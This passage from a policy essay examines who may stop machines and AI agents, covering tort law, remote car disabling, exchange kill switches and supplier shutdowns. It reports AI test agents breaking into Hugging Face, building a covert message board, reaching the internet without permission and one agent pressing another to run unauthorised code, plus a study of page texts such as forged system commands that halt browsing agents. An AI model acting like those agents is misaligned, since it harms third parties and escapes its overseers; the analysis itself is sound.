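Software agents can threaten people too, usually by overloading or breaking into their computers. A website's owner may block an agent that does this. Whether she may also disable it is a separate question, because the agent runs on someone else's computer.

American courts will sometimes help a person under threat. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), the auction site eBay sued a company whose software sent it about 100,000 requests a day to copy its listings. eBay had tried to block the software, but Bidder's Edge got round the blocks by using other internet addresses. Although the requests took up only a small part of eBay's capacity, the judge ordered the company to stop, because he reasoned that if he allowed it, others would do the same and together they could overload the site.

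Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, sent six rounds of critical emails to thousands of the company's staff and evaded its filters. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court refused, by four votes to three, to extend trespass to chattels (the wrong of interfering with someone's movable property) to his emails, because they neither damaged Intel's computers nor slowed them down.

Intel had no claim against Hamidi, but it could keep filtering his emails. The court quoted a standard summary of American tort law, under which an owner may use reasonable force to protect a possession even from harmless interference. A site owner may therefore block an AI agent even if she could not win a lawsuit against whoever runs it.

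The law on disabling the agent is much stricter. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage someone else's computer without authorisation by sending it a command, and making a program unavailable counts as damage. The Act has no exception for self-defence. When Congress authorised companies in 2015 to take defensive measures on their own networks, it excluded measures that destroy or disable other people's systems. A later bill would have let victims enter an attacker's computer to disrupt the attack, but it did not pass.

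Using AI to strike back may add to a victim's legal risk. Perez notes that a US executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. A victim who used her own AI agent against an attacker could fit that description.

Someone is allowed to break a robot that attacks her but not a program that does, mainly because a pedestrian can see which robot is pushing her, while the computer that an online attack appears to come from often belongs to another victim. Vigilantes who wipe insecure devices to keep criminals from hijacking them are even harder to defend, since the devices' owners have attacked nobody.

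### How Hugging Face defended itself

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face stopped them without touching anyone else's computers. The agents had uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers run their code. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

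Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, removed their foothold, rebuilt the compromised machines and cancelled the stolen credentials, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company also reported the intrusion to the police. When it published this account on 16 July, it still did not know which model had powered the attack. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, partly because it found credentials in the agents' files that matched ones Hugging Face knew an attacker had taken.

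Hugging Face did not need to know whose agents they were, because it was acting only on its own property. A program on the captured machines checked a public dataset on Hugging Face's platform every five seconds for new instructions to the agents, so the company had every right to cut that channel.

Hugging Face would have had to identify the right target before counterattacking. The agents had launched part of the attack from a workspace that an unconnected customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company, and had stored files in a third party's account elsewhere. If Hugging Face had attacked the apparent source, it might have destroyed that customer's work while the agents carried on from another machine.

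The defence protected only Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's tests were breaking further into OpenAI's own systems. Only OpenAI could end the tests, and it did so after its monitoring raised an alert that day.

Hugging Face also found that a supplier can hinder a defender. It first tried to analyse a log of the attack, which held more than 17,000 events, using commercial models hosted by other companies. Their safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights that it could run itself. A company without such a model might have the right to defend itself but lack the tools when it needed them.

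### Persuading an agent to stop

Besides blocking a malicious AI agent or striking back at it, a site owner can add text to her pages that persuades it to abandon its task. This works because AI agents read the pages they visit, and she changes only her own site.

Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, built a benchmark called KILLBENCH to measure how well this works. It contains 550 harmful tasks for web-browsing agents, such as harassing people, spreading misinformation, collecting personal details and probing sites for security flaws. Each request uses one of ten known tricks for getting a model to comply. The researchers put a text on the second page the agent visits. They count a halt only if the agent stops as soon as it encounters the text, before doing anything harmful, and they exclude trials in which it had already refused.

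Researchers compared how often four texts halted AI agents. AutoGuard, a text they selected by trial and error to convince an agent that its task is illegitimate, halted agents in 47.1% of trials on average. A forged system command did so in 46.3%, a legal notice citing computer-crime laws in 22.6%, and a string of characters that an optimisation program had chosen to trigger refusals in 3.7%.

They also tested three versions of the agent. One read only text, and another could also see images of the pages. The operator of the third had told it in advance to ignore any stop signal on a page. The table first gives the average halt rate across all four texts and all three versions, then the rate for each version, using whichever text worked best in each case.

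| Model | Average | Text-only agent | Agent that sees images | Agent told to ignore stop signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.2% | 96.6% | 91.9% | 20.2% |
| Grok-4.3 | 42.4% | 89.4% | 98.1% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3.6 | 25.7% | 47.8% | 75.5% | 13.5% |
| Gemma4 | 8.9% | 22.4% | 25.7% | 1.3% |

The fourth version ran on a copy of Qwen3.5 with its safety training removed. It halted in 19.0% of trials on average and in 39.5% with the most effective text. The legal notice halted it in only 0.2% of trials, compared with 73.5% for the text-only GPT-5.2 agent.

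An operator can therefore defeat most of these texts by warning the agent about them. Malicious operators are the most likely to do this, so the method is probably more useful against agents released by careless people. The rates are also upper limits, because every agent in the test saw the text unless it had already refused, whereas a real one might never open the right page. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once, and the models they tested are no longer the newest.

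The results for harmless agents are worse, because every text the researchers tested also disrupted their work. An agent running on GPT-5.2 completed 78.7% of the benchmark's 250 benign tasks without any added text. With AutoGuard on the page it completed 22.0%, with the legal notice 1.6% and with the forged command 0.8%. Even the string of characters, which stopped hardly any harmful agents, reduced the figure to 48.4%.

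An owner who wants no agents on her site may not mind that the forged command also stops harmless ones, and she is entitled to turn them away. But she cannot justify stopping them this way as self-defence, since they don't threaten her. The command can also disrupt an agent's work more than a block does. A blocked agent can take its shopping list to another site, while one that obeys the command may abandon the whole list. The forged command is the most troubling of the four because attackers use the same kind of deception to hijack other people's agents.

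Lee and colleagues suggest putting the text only on pages where an agent could do the most damage, such as those for account settings, payments or bulk downloads. This would be more proportionate because a customer's agent could still browse the shop, though it would probably give up at the checkout.

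## The case for leaving the decision to the owner

People arrange their lives around things they expect to keep working. Someone takes a job across town because she has a car, and a shop lets its courier go because it has a delivery robot. A shopper whose AI agent stops before completing her grocery order may find out only when the food doesn't arrive. If lenders, makers or strangers may disable these things whenever they like, nobody can safely rely on them.

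Leaving the decision to the owner also limits the power others have over the owner. Anyone who can switch off a machine you depend on can make you do what they want, often without actually switching it off. A shop that needs its robot will hesitate to dispute the maker's bill if the maker can disable the robot.

Companies have already used this kind of pressure. In 2017 the speaker maker Sonos asked its customers to accept a privacy policy that let it collect more data. Anyone who refused would get no more software updates, and a spokesperson warned that "over time their product may cease to function". In *The Internet of Torts* (2019), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof describes a woman whose car loan forbade her to drive outside four counties. When she fled from an abusive husband to a shelter outside that area, the loan company sent a tow truck for the car. Crootof argues that companies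 have a reason to write stricter terms once they can detect and punish breaches.

Owners also tend to know what depends on the machine at a given moment. A lender that remotely disables a car over a late payment does not know whether there is a sick child in the back seat. Under this view, outsiders could ask the owner to stop a machine, or ask a court to order it, but could not stop it themselves. The chip maker Nvidia has objected to kill switches in its processors on similar grounds.

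### From the tow truck to the remote switch

Crootof's main example is the car loan. American lenders used to wait until a borrower had missed two or more monthly payments in a row, because repossessing a car is expensive. In the meantime they would usually contact her and negotiate a part payment or a longer loan. Some states required lenders to give notice before repossessing the car, or gave the borrower a right to catch up on her payments.

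If the talks failed, the lender could send an agent to take the car, but only if the agent did not breach the peace. Courts in Connecticut and New York have held that taking a car over the owner's spoken objection is a breach. A locked garage also kept the agent out. The lender then had to involve the state, and courts often required this even when the contract allowed the agent to enter the borrower's home. In Hohfeld's terms, the borrower had a power, because her objection ended the lender's permission to take the car without official help.

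A starter interrupt, a device that prevents the engine from starting, removes that power. A lender can trigger it remotely within days of a missed payment. Nobody comes to the door, so the borrower has nobody to object to. Crootof notes that disabling the car this way would be a crime if the contract did not permit it.

A lender can restore a disabled car with another command, but the harm in the meantime may be permanent. Crootof cites reports of parents who could not take a child to the emergency room, people stranded in dangerous neighbourhoods, and lenders disabling cars that were idling at a junction. One man said his lender repeatedly shut down his car even though he was up to date with his $362 monthly payments. He could have shown a repossession agent his receipts, but because the lender disabled the car remotely, he had to rig the starter with a screwdriver to get home. These are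 individual press accounts, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

Crootof also acknowledges that remote disabling has benefits. It avoids confrontations over repossession, which can turn violent, and it makes lenders more willing to finance people with poor credit. A complete ban might therefore prevent some borrowers from getting a car at all.

### Who disabled what, and why

Lenders at least have an unpaid debt to point to. In several other cases the customer had broken no agreement.

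In July 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* from its customers' Kindle e-readers because the company selling that edition did not have the rights to it. Amazon refunded the price. One student sued after losing the text his notes referred to. In the settlement Amazon promised not to delete books from Kindles in the United States except in limited circumstances, such as under a court order. Amazon had a respectable reason for the deletion, but its customers had bought the book in good faith and got no warning.

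In 2016, the smart-home company Nest ended support for Revolv, a hub that let people control their lights and other devices from a phone, for commercial reasons. The hub was useless without a company server. Nest offered refunds, and the US Federal Trade Commission closed its inquiry without taking action. The same year, the lighting company TCP shut down the server behind its smart bulbs. Customers lost the remote control they had paid extra for, but the bulbs still gave light. A maker can limit the damage from a shutdown by designing a device that keeps its basic function without the server.

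In 2017 Denis Grisak, who invented and sold an internet-connected garage door opener called Garadget, angrily cut off a customer who had complained on the company's forum and left a one-star review on Amazon. Grisak blocked the customer's unit from the server and told him to return it for a refund. The customer had not yet started using the opener, so he lost little. Crootof points out that someone already using it might have been locked out or left with a garage that would not close.

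The reason is less clear in a case that Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to nuke smart vacuum* recounts from the owner's side. Harishankar Narayanan, an engineer, noticed that his iLife A11 robot vacuum was constantly sending data to its maker, and he blocked the servers that received it. Soon afterwards the vacuum would not turn on. It worked after technicians at the service centre reset its software, but it failed again at his home. He found what he took to be a remote kill command in its logs, and he got the vacuum running offline with his own hardware and code. He could not tell whether somebody had disabled it to punish him or an automatic rule had disabled it.

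An owner without his skills would probably have thrown the vacuum away. Unlike the Garadget customer, he also had no explanation to argue with.

### Why the company seldom pays

Suppose a lender disables a car at a junction and a van hits it, injuring the driver. Crootof goes through the driver's possible claims against the lender and finds an obstacle to each.

The contract probably limits what she can recover. Nest's terms, for instance, capped its liability at twice what the customer had paid. American sales law presumes that a clause limiting damages for bodily injury from consumer goods is unfair, but it makes no such presumption for property damage. Many companies include clauses that a court would probably not enforce but that may still discourage customers from suing.

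She could argue that the car breached the law's implied guarantee that goods are fit for ordinary use. But the guarantee covers the car's condition when she bought it, and the car worked perfectly then. For a device that mainly delivers a service, such as a smart speaker, courts may find that the guarantee does not apply.

Trespass to chattels, the claim eBay made against Bidder's Edge, looks more promising because the lender interfered with the borrower's car. However, she has to show that she did not consent, and the lender can reply that she agreed to remote disabling when she signed the loan.

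Product liability law covers manufacturing faults, design faults and inadequate warnings. The starter interrupt worked as its maker intended, and the contract warned her about it. She could argue that the design is unsafe because it can disable a car at a junction, but she would have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, and the maker might answer that detecting such situations would cost too much. Crootof adds that one test for design faults depends on what consumers expect. That test will protect people less as they get used to companies switching things off remotely, even though the danger is the same.

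For negligence, the driver must show that the lender owed her a duty of care and breached it. The answer may depend on the comparison a judge chooses:

- If the lender resembles a repossession agent, it has few duties beyond keeping the peace.
- If it resembles an electricity company, it must give notice that reflects the danger of a disconnection, and it may not cut her off to force payment of a bill that she genuinely disputes. But utilities generally owe these duties only to their customers, so the van's driver would get nothing.

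Even then, she has to show that the lender caused her injury. Crootof points out in *Introducing the Internet of Torts* that the van was the direct cause, and a court may treat it as breaking the causal chain between the lender's command and the injury.

### What Crootof would change

Crootof proposes a duty not to interfere remotely with a device in a way that creates a foreseeable risk of physical harm or property damage. Companies would owe it to bystanders as well as users, so the van's driver could sue too.

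The care required would depend on the device and the company's reason for disabling it. Disabling a pacemaker, which may kill someone, would require more care than disabling a fitness tracker, which is a nuisance. Crootof would hold a company to a higher standard when it acts for its own benefit, and perhaps presume it liable even without fault. The standard could be lower if the company was genuinely trying to obey a new regulation or protect the public. She would also look closely at "breaches" of terms that the company wrote for itself. Someone who stops paying for a service has less reason to complain about losing it than someone who alters a device to limit its surveillance, which is close to what Narayanan did.

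Courts could establish the duty in several ways:

1. They could read into every contract a guarantee that any interference will be reasonable. Crootof thinks this may only be a temporary solution, because companies would write weaker guarantees of their own and judges often defer to the written terms.
2. They could recognise an "interference defect" as a new kind of product defect. It would cover interference that makes a device dangerous, whether by hurting someone directly, by cutting off a critical service or by exposing the user to someone else. A court could award damages or order the company to restore the service.
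3. For devices such as pacemakers, fire alarms and cars, they could treat the company as a fiduciary, like a doctor or lawyer, who must act loyally towards the person relying on them. A fiduciary could not disable a device as punishment or to extract better terms, and a court could award punitive damages if it did.

Alongside any of these, Crootof would have courts presume that a company cannot disclaim liability for foreseeable physical harm caused by its interference. She would also relax the rules on causation, so that a lender who strands a driver at a junction could still be liable if someone else's van hits her.

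Crootof's *Accountability for the Internet of Torts* suggests that companies might have to involve the state before disabling a device, as they do in a contested physical repossession. This would come closest to restoring the borrower's old power to object. It would be especially useful where software decides whom to cut off, because software repeats its mistakes and leaves the customer with nobody to persuade.

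Most of these proposals work only after someone has been hurt, and Crootof recognises that many cases would never reach a judge. Lawsuits are expensive, and many contracts send disputes to private arbitration. Greater liability would also give companies a reason to monitor their customers more closely. Because the main duty she proposes concerns injury and damage, it would have done little for Revolv's customers, who mostly lost money and convenience.

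Her proposals are meant to make companies consider the person affected before they act, not to give owners a veto. A company would still be entitled to disable a dangerous device if it did so carefully, and usually to simply stop an unpaid subscription.

### Rules that require a warning

Some American laws limit electronic self-help, in which a seller or lender disables a product remotely instead of going to court. The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, a model law on software licences that only Virginia and Maryland adopted, allowed it only if the customer had separately agreed to it and had received 15 days' notice. The act also banned self-help that the seller had reason to know would seriously harm public health or safety. This ban is unusual because it protects people outside the contract.

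Connecticut has a similar rule for lenders. The borrower must separately agree to electronic self-help, and the lender must warn her at least 15 days before using it, telling her what she has supposedly done wrong and whom she can contact about it. The man with the screwdriver could have used those 15 days to send in his receipts. Requiring separate agreement is probably less useful, since a borrower who needs a car will sign whatever the lender requires.

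In California, used-car dealers who lend to their own customers must warn a buyer several days before using a starter interrupt to disable the car, and again at least 48 hours before. In an emergency, the buyer must be able to start the car for at least 24 hours after the dealer first disables it. This lets a parent drive a child to hospital and delays the lender by only a day.

None of these rules helps when a maker stops supporting a product that the customer has fully paid for. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which is due to apply in full from December 2027, will require makers of connected products to fix security flaws for a stated period, normally at least five years, and to show buyers the month and year in which it ends. But the Act does not generally oblige a maker to keep running the server that a device needs.

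In the United States the FTC has relied mainly on its general powers against unfair and deceptive practices. In 2024 its staff looked at 184 smart products and found that the makers of nearly 89% of them did not disclose on their websites how long they would provide software updates. A shop comparing two delivery robots would have trouble finding out which maker planned to end updates sooner.

### What Montana's Right to Compute Act does

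Montana has gone furthest towards writing the owner's case into law, but it protects owners only from the government. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) lets state and local bodies restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only where this is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Its definition of computing resources covers both the delivery robot and the model that steers it.

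The Act restricts only officials, and nobody in the bricking cases above was an official. A Montana city that wanted to ban the shop's robot might have to justify the ban under this test, but the robot's maker, as a private company, could still disable it over an unpaid bill.

The bill the Montana Legislature first considered also had a shutdown rule. It would have required organisations using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time, and to have a tested plan for running the facility without AI. Legislators removed these requirements, and MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes the change as softening the bill.

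The final Act requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which the organisation may write after the AI system is in use. The original bill also listed the ability to shut down such systems as an example of a compelling government interest, but the final text replaced that example with having a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so Montana could still argue that a shutdown rule serves a compelling interest, but it would have to do so without the legislature's explicit support.

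Critics warn that laws like this may mainly benefit large corporations by making it harder for states and local governments to regulate AI projects, according to Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US*. Gizmodo also reports that Montana's law is nearly identical to a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts state legislation. A similar New Hampshire bill did not become law in 2026 because legislators sent it for further study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

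### When the owner is absent, careless or dangerous

An owner's veto works well only if the owner is present and reasonably careful. A shop's robot may stall across the doors of a fire station while the shop is closed. OpenAI took about a week to end the tests in which agents had broken into Hugging Face. Some owners also intend harm. If a man sets an agent to harass his former partner and only he may stop it, she has to rely on his goodwill.

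Crootof describes a connected car that detects that its driver is drunk. Most people would probably want the car to refuse to start, even though the driver owns it and wants to go home. She also describes a remote update that Tesla used in 2018 to shorten the Model 3's braking distance by 19 feet (almost 6 metres), after Consumer Reports found that it took longer to stop than comparable cars. If every owner could have refused that update, pedestrians would have shared the risk without having a say.

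The owner's case is weakest for these outsiders. A borrower at least signed a contract and got a car in return, but the pedestrian in front of the delivery robot agreed to nothing and gains nothing from the shop's freedom to decide when the robot stops. The argument that nobody should have unchecked power over another person's life applies to her too, because if only the owner may stop the robot, the owner has power over everyone on the pavement.

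Owners sometimes want others to be able to disable their property too. In 2022 Russian troops looted John Deere tractors and harvesters from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and took some of them to Chechnya, where they found that someone had locked the machines remotely. The lock protected the dealer against the thieves, and a rule against all remote disabling would have prohibited it.

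The owner's case justifies demanding notice, a stated cause and a remedy from anyone who disables another person's machine, but it does not justify a veto. Notice cannot always come first. A lender can wait 15 days for its money, but a pedestrian who needs to stop a robot to save a child has no time to ask the shop's permission. She can tell the shop afterwards, or the robot can report automatically that someone has pressed its button. There is seldom an excuse for not warning the owner of a planned shutdown, and the warning should come early enough for the owner to object or make other arrangements.

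A stated cause is useful only if somebody can check it and reject it. Grisak openly said why he cut off his customer, and his reason was still a bad one. If the person who disables a machine is also the only judge of whether it was right to do so, the owner is still in that person's power, even if that person gives a reason.

The remedy should match what the owner has lost. A refund was reasonable for a Revolv hub, but a driver stranded at a junction needs her car to start, and money a year later is a poor substitute. California's emergency restart is a better model for machines that people depend on, as long as restarting them endangers nobody else.

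## The case for suppliers and platform operators

Suppose an update to the model that steers the shop's delivery robot makes it misread a certain kind of crossing about once every 1,000 days. The shop would see about one incident in nearly three years and might blame the weather. A provider that runs the same model for 1,000 robots would see about one a day. Within a week or two, its engineers could notice that the incidents began after the update and restore the earlier version for everyone.

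The provider can also stop an AI system more selectively than anyone else. It can suspend one version of a model, one customer's account or one kind of task, whereas a pedestrian can only halt the robot in front of her.

Often only the supplier can shut an AI system down. A company could once unplug a computer in its own building, but it cannot do that to a system on a vendor's servers, as the technology lawyer Nikki Bhargava points out in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. According to *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* (Duffus and May, 2026), the vendor often has the power to take a bank's AI offline, although the bank has to answer to regulators. Duffus and May work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks, so they have an interest in the problem seeming urgent. But any customer who rents software on someone else's servers depends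 on the supplier in a similar way.

The owner of an AI system often knows less about a fault than the supplier does, and may be unable to stop it. Supporters of a supplier's right to intervene would therefore let the supplier stop the system without waiting for the owner's permission and justify the decision afterwards.

### Three things a supplier can do

A supplier could put the shop's robot out of action in three ways:

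- The provider could suspend the shop's account, which withdraws its own service.
- An online marketplace could stop sending the robot orders, which refuses it entry to a platform.
- The robot's maker could send a command that locks its wheels, which reaches into the customer's machine.

Withdrawing a service is the easiest intervention to justify, because the supplier only stops its own activity. Suppliers' standard terms commonly let them suspend an account for misuse or a security risk. It would be strange to make a company keep running a model it reasonably believes is dangerous.

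OpenAI paused its own staff's access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, after seeing unwanted behaviour during limited internal use that its tests had missed. It wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring. The pause caused little disruption because no outside customer depended on the model.

Some laws require a provider to withdraw its service. California's AI Transparency Act requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. According to Perez, a Chinese technical document for AI services calls for suspending a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day. A fixed count makes suspension predictable, but whether it is fair depends on what the law forbids.

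A platform needs a better reason to refuse entry to an AI system than a provider needs to withdraw its service, because the provider withholds only its own work, while the platform also controls access to other people. A marketplace that bars a shop's delivery robot keeps it from customers who wanted its deliveries, and the shop may have no other way to reach them. This hardly matters when a small website blocks an agent, but matters a great deal when most of a trade passes through one platform.

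A platform that can block a program may not have a legal right to do so. LinkedIn blocked hiQ, a company that was using software to copy data from its site. hiQ won a preliminary injunction against the block, and an appeals court twice upheld the injunction. A court did not uphold the ban on copying in LinkedIn's user agreement until November 2022, more than five years after the dispute began. The two companies then agreed to a permanent injunction against hiQ. Perez points out that LinkedIn won through contract and settlement, without a court recognising a general right to exclude. He expects disputes over blocking AI agents to start from cases like this.

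A supplier needs the strongest justification to alter a customer's machine remotely, because the customer owns it. The supplier usually does this through a connection the customer accepted for another purpose, such as updates. An unpaid bill may justify closing the shop's account, but the earlier cases of remote bricking suggest that it is a poor reason to lock the wheels of a robot the shop has paid for. A serious danger to other people would be a much better reason.

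This order ranks actions by how far the supplier intrudes, which may not match how much harm they do. Suspending an account might strand the robot on a tram line, while an update to the robot itself might only lower its top speed. A supplier therefore needs a reason that justifies the kind of action, and a stronger one if the consequences are serious.

### How exchanges stop a trading program

Securities exchanges have had to work out who may stop a program that belongs to someone else. Trading firms use algorithms that can send orders far faster than people can check them, so a faulty one may flood the market before anyone at the firm notices. Rules under MiFID II, the main EU law on financial markets, therefore require both the firms and the trading venues to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel orders that have not yet led to a trade.

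The rule on *Kill functionality* requires investment firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, at every venue they are connected to. A firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. That should help it stop one faulty algorithm without stopping the others. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2017), considers the kill function essential, particularly when an algorithm is not behaving as expected.

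The trading venue has its own kill switch in case the trading firm's fails. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) sets out who may use it and when.

| What the venue can do | Who can prompt it, or when |
|---|---|
| Suspend a firm's or a trader's access | The venue itself, the firm, its clearing member, the regulator or, if its rules provide for this, the central counterparty |
| Cancel a firm's unexecuted orders | The firm asks because it is technically unable to delete them; the order book contains erroneous duplicates; or the venue or the regulator has suspended access |
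| Cancel completed trades | The venue's own trading system or its controls on volatility have malfunctioned |

The clearing member and the central counterparty can ask for a suspension because they guarantee the firm's trades and may lose money if the firm cannot pay. They have this right even though they own neither the algorithm nor the exchange.

Suppose a firm's algorithm gets stuck and sends the same order hundreds of times.

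1. The venue's monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds.
2. The firm tries to cancel the orders with its own switch.
3. If that fails, the firm asks the venue to cancel them. The venue can also cancel the duplicates without being asked.
4. If the algorithm keeps sending orders, the venue can suspend the firm's access and cancel whatever remains.

Completed trades would normally stand, because the fault was the firm's and the venue's power to undo trades covers malfunctions in its own systems. The rules thus provide more grounds for the milder action than for undoing trades.

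The European Commission sets no notice period before a cancellation, since a warning would give the algorithm time to do more damage. Instead, each trading venue must tell firms the rules in advance. Its conditions for members must include its policy on using the kill function, and it must publish a cancellation policy that covers timing, procedures, reporting and how to resolve disputes. It may keep some exact thresholds private, such as the number of orders per second that triggers a limit.

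The venue's compliance staff must have access to the switch at all times, or direct contact with people who do. This matters because staff who earn money from trading may be slow to interrupt it.

An AI provider could copy most of this without waiting for a new law. It could publish its grounds for suspending an agent, list who may ask for a suspension, and tell customers how to contest one. For the shop, the list might include the city whose pavements the robot uses.

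Trading is an easier case than most, though. An exchange cancels orders on its own system and leaves the firm's algorithm running, so it doesn't need access to the firm's machines. An unexecuted order is also simple to define, whereas stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in a mess. Even in trading, a cancellation can hurt a firm by removing an order it had placed to limit its losses. The rules also need regulators to enforce them, and national regulators had been supervising some areas of algorithmic trading differently. ESMA (2026) issued a briefing on those areas in February, which also touches on AI.

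### The recall that left every car on the road

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States over Autosteer, a feature that helps steer the car. Tesla carried out the recall by sending a software update that added restrictions and more alerts to make drivers pay attention. Perez notes that no car left service.

Tesla remotely altered two million cars that it had already sold, which is the most intrusive of the three supplier actions. The justification was unusually good, however, because the federal safety regulator backed the recall, the danger extended to people who had never bought a Tesla, and owners could still drive their cars.

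An exchange that suspends a firm stops all of its trading there, including by algorithms that work properly. Tesla changed one feature without taking any cars out of service. A supplier that can repair a fault this way may not need to stop the system at all, and the owner then loses much less. But if the repair doesn't work, every faulty car is still on the road and could hit someone, a risk that taking the cars out of service would have removed.

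The shop's provider has the same choice. It could set the model to avoid the crossings it misreads and leave the robots running elsewhere, which would be better if the engineers understood the fault. If they knew only that robots were rolling into traffic, the engineers should stop the robots first.

### What AI companies do when their own models misbehave

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that automated monitors now page researchers and security engineers when a model does something misaligned or dangerous. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

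The company is working towards tiered responses, and eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown. It also promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

On 2 September 2026 OpenAI repeated the plan in a letter to Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company did not supply the logs of the July incident. Casar called its unwillingness to share information "deeply concerning".

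The 30 minutes is only the time allowed for checking an alert. The consultant Goryachev (2026) points out in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* that OpenAI has not said how long it takes to stop an agent after an alert. Software can also do a lot in half an hour. During the July incident, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent then ran the code.

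The incident also weakens the claim that suppliers notice what others miss. In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these findings were. They rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board, but the tests resumed and by 8 July the agents had built another message board.

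OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A supplier is well placed to spot a pattern, but someone there has to look for it and pass on the warning.

The leading developers' published safety frameworks say little about stopping a model that is already in use. Perez examined three of them:

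- Anthropic's commits it to delay development and deployment as needed in two of the three scenarios it sets out for its competitors' behaviour.
- Google DeepMind's response to an unacceptable risk is to withhold deployment.
- OpenAI's commits it to halt further development of a model that reaches its "Critical" level of capability until it has specified adequate safeguards.

None of the three provides for halting a model that is already running. Microsoft's more general standard comes closer, since it calls for developers to describe how they would turn features off and how long that would take to reach every user. But it presupposes this ability rather than requiring developers to build it. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable, but each company judges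 that for itself.

A company can stop a model without having promised to. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, but development continued. The gap in the frameworks matters more to outsiders, because a customer or bystander who thinks a deployed model should be stopped has no public commitment to hold the developer to.

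### What customers ask their suppliers for

Some companies now want clauses in their AI contracts that let them have a vendor's system stopped, Bhargava told TechTarget. They do not always know when a vendor has switched on AI functions in software they already use, and they cannot intervene in the vendor's system if those functions go wrong.

Goryachev explains that a customer acting alone can cancel an agent's credentials and take it offline within its own systems, but has no authority beyond them.

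Duffus and May advise banks to ask vendors to commit to reporting incidents promptly, giving notice of model changes, and passing on complaints that suggest something is wrong. They also warn that an employee a bank names to stop a system has no real authority to do so if the vendor's contract doesn't grant it. In a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US banking professionals, about 72% said they felt least prepared either for stopping a model or for reporting AI failures to regulators, but the figure does not separate the two answers.

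These requests support only part of the suppliers' case. Customers evidently want suppliers to be able to disable a system and to do so when asked, much as a trading firm can ask an exchange to cancel orders the firm cannot delete itself, but they have not asked suppliers to overrule them.

### When a stop is good for business

A supplier may say it is stopping a system for safety when its real aim is to protect its income. For example, the marketplace might exclude the shop's robot as unsafe because the marketplace is about to launch its own robot.

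Apple's dispute with the games company Epic shows how hard this can be to police. A court ordered Apple to let apps link to purchases outside its App Store. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the sales, limited where the links could appear and showed users a warning screen first. The court found that Apple had designed the warning to put people off, though a warning can look like consumer protection. It held Apple in contempt. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding but narrowed the remedy, and in June 2026 the US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case.

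A supplier can also be too slow to stop a system because it would lose money by doing so. A provider that charges for every hour a robot runs, for example, loses income from the whole fleet when it suspends the model. A right to stop the robots doesn't remove that incentive, so the provider would need a duty to stop them in defined circumstances, like the one California's licensing rule imposes.

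Suppliers can fairly reply that a danger may be real even if the company that stops it profits from doing so. The exchanges deal with this by publishing the grounds in advance and providing a way to dispute each decision. This works less well if the supplier holds all the evidence. If members of Congress could not get OpenAI's logs by asking for them, a corner shop disputing a suspension is unlikely to do better. A supplier with the right to stop a customer's system should therefore have to keep the relevant records and show them to whoever reviews the decision.

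### When the customer cannot do without the service

A supplier that suspends a faulty model may cut off a hospital's appointment system or a bank's fraud checks. This could harm patients and account holders who had no say in choosing the supplier.

Duffus and May use this to argue for preparation. They say the kill switch "exists only on paper" if managers will not switch off a failing system because essential work would stop. They want banks to have a tested fallback, such as manual processing, simpler rules or another system. The customer should arrange this, because the supplier may not know what depends on its model. But a small clinic may be unable to afford a second system, and there may no longer be enough trained staff to take over some tasks.

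Suppliers can reduce the harm by doing less than a full shutdown. They could slow the model down, block only the dangerous use, or switch customers to an earlier version. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services require providers to tell users before a service ends.

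A supplier does not have to keep a dangerous model running, even if a customer depends on it. If a model that sets drug doses starts getting them wrong, the hospital's dependence on it is a reason to stop it sooner.

### Suppliers and governments

Two recent disputes concerned what a supplier could do to a public institution.

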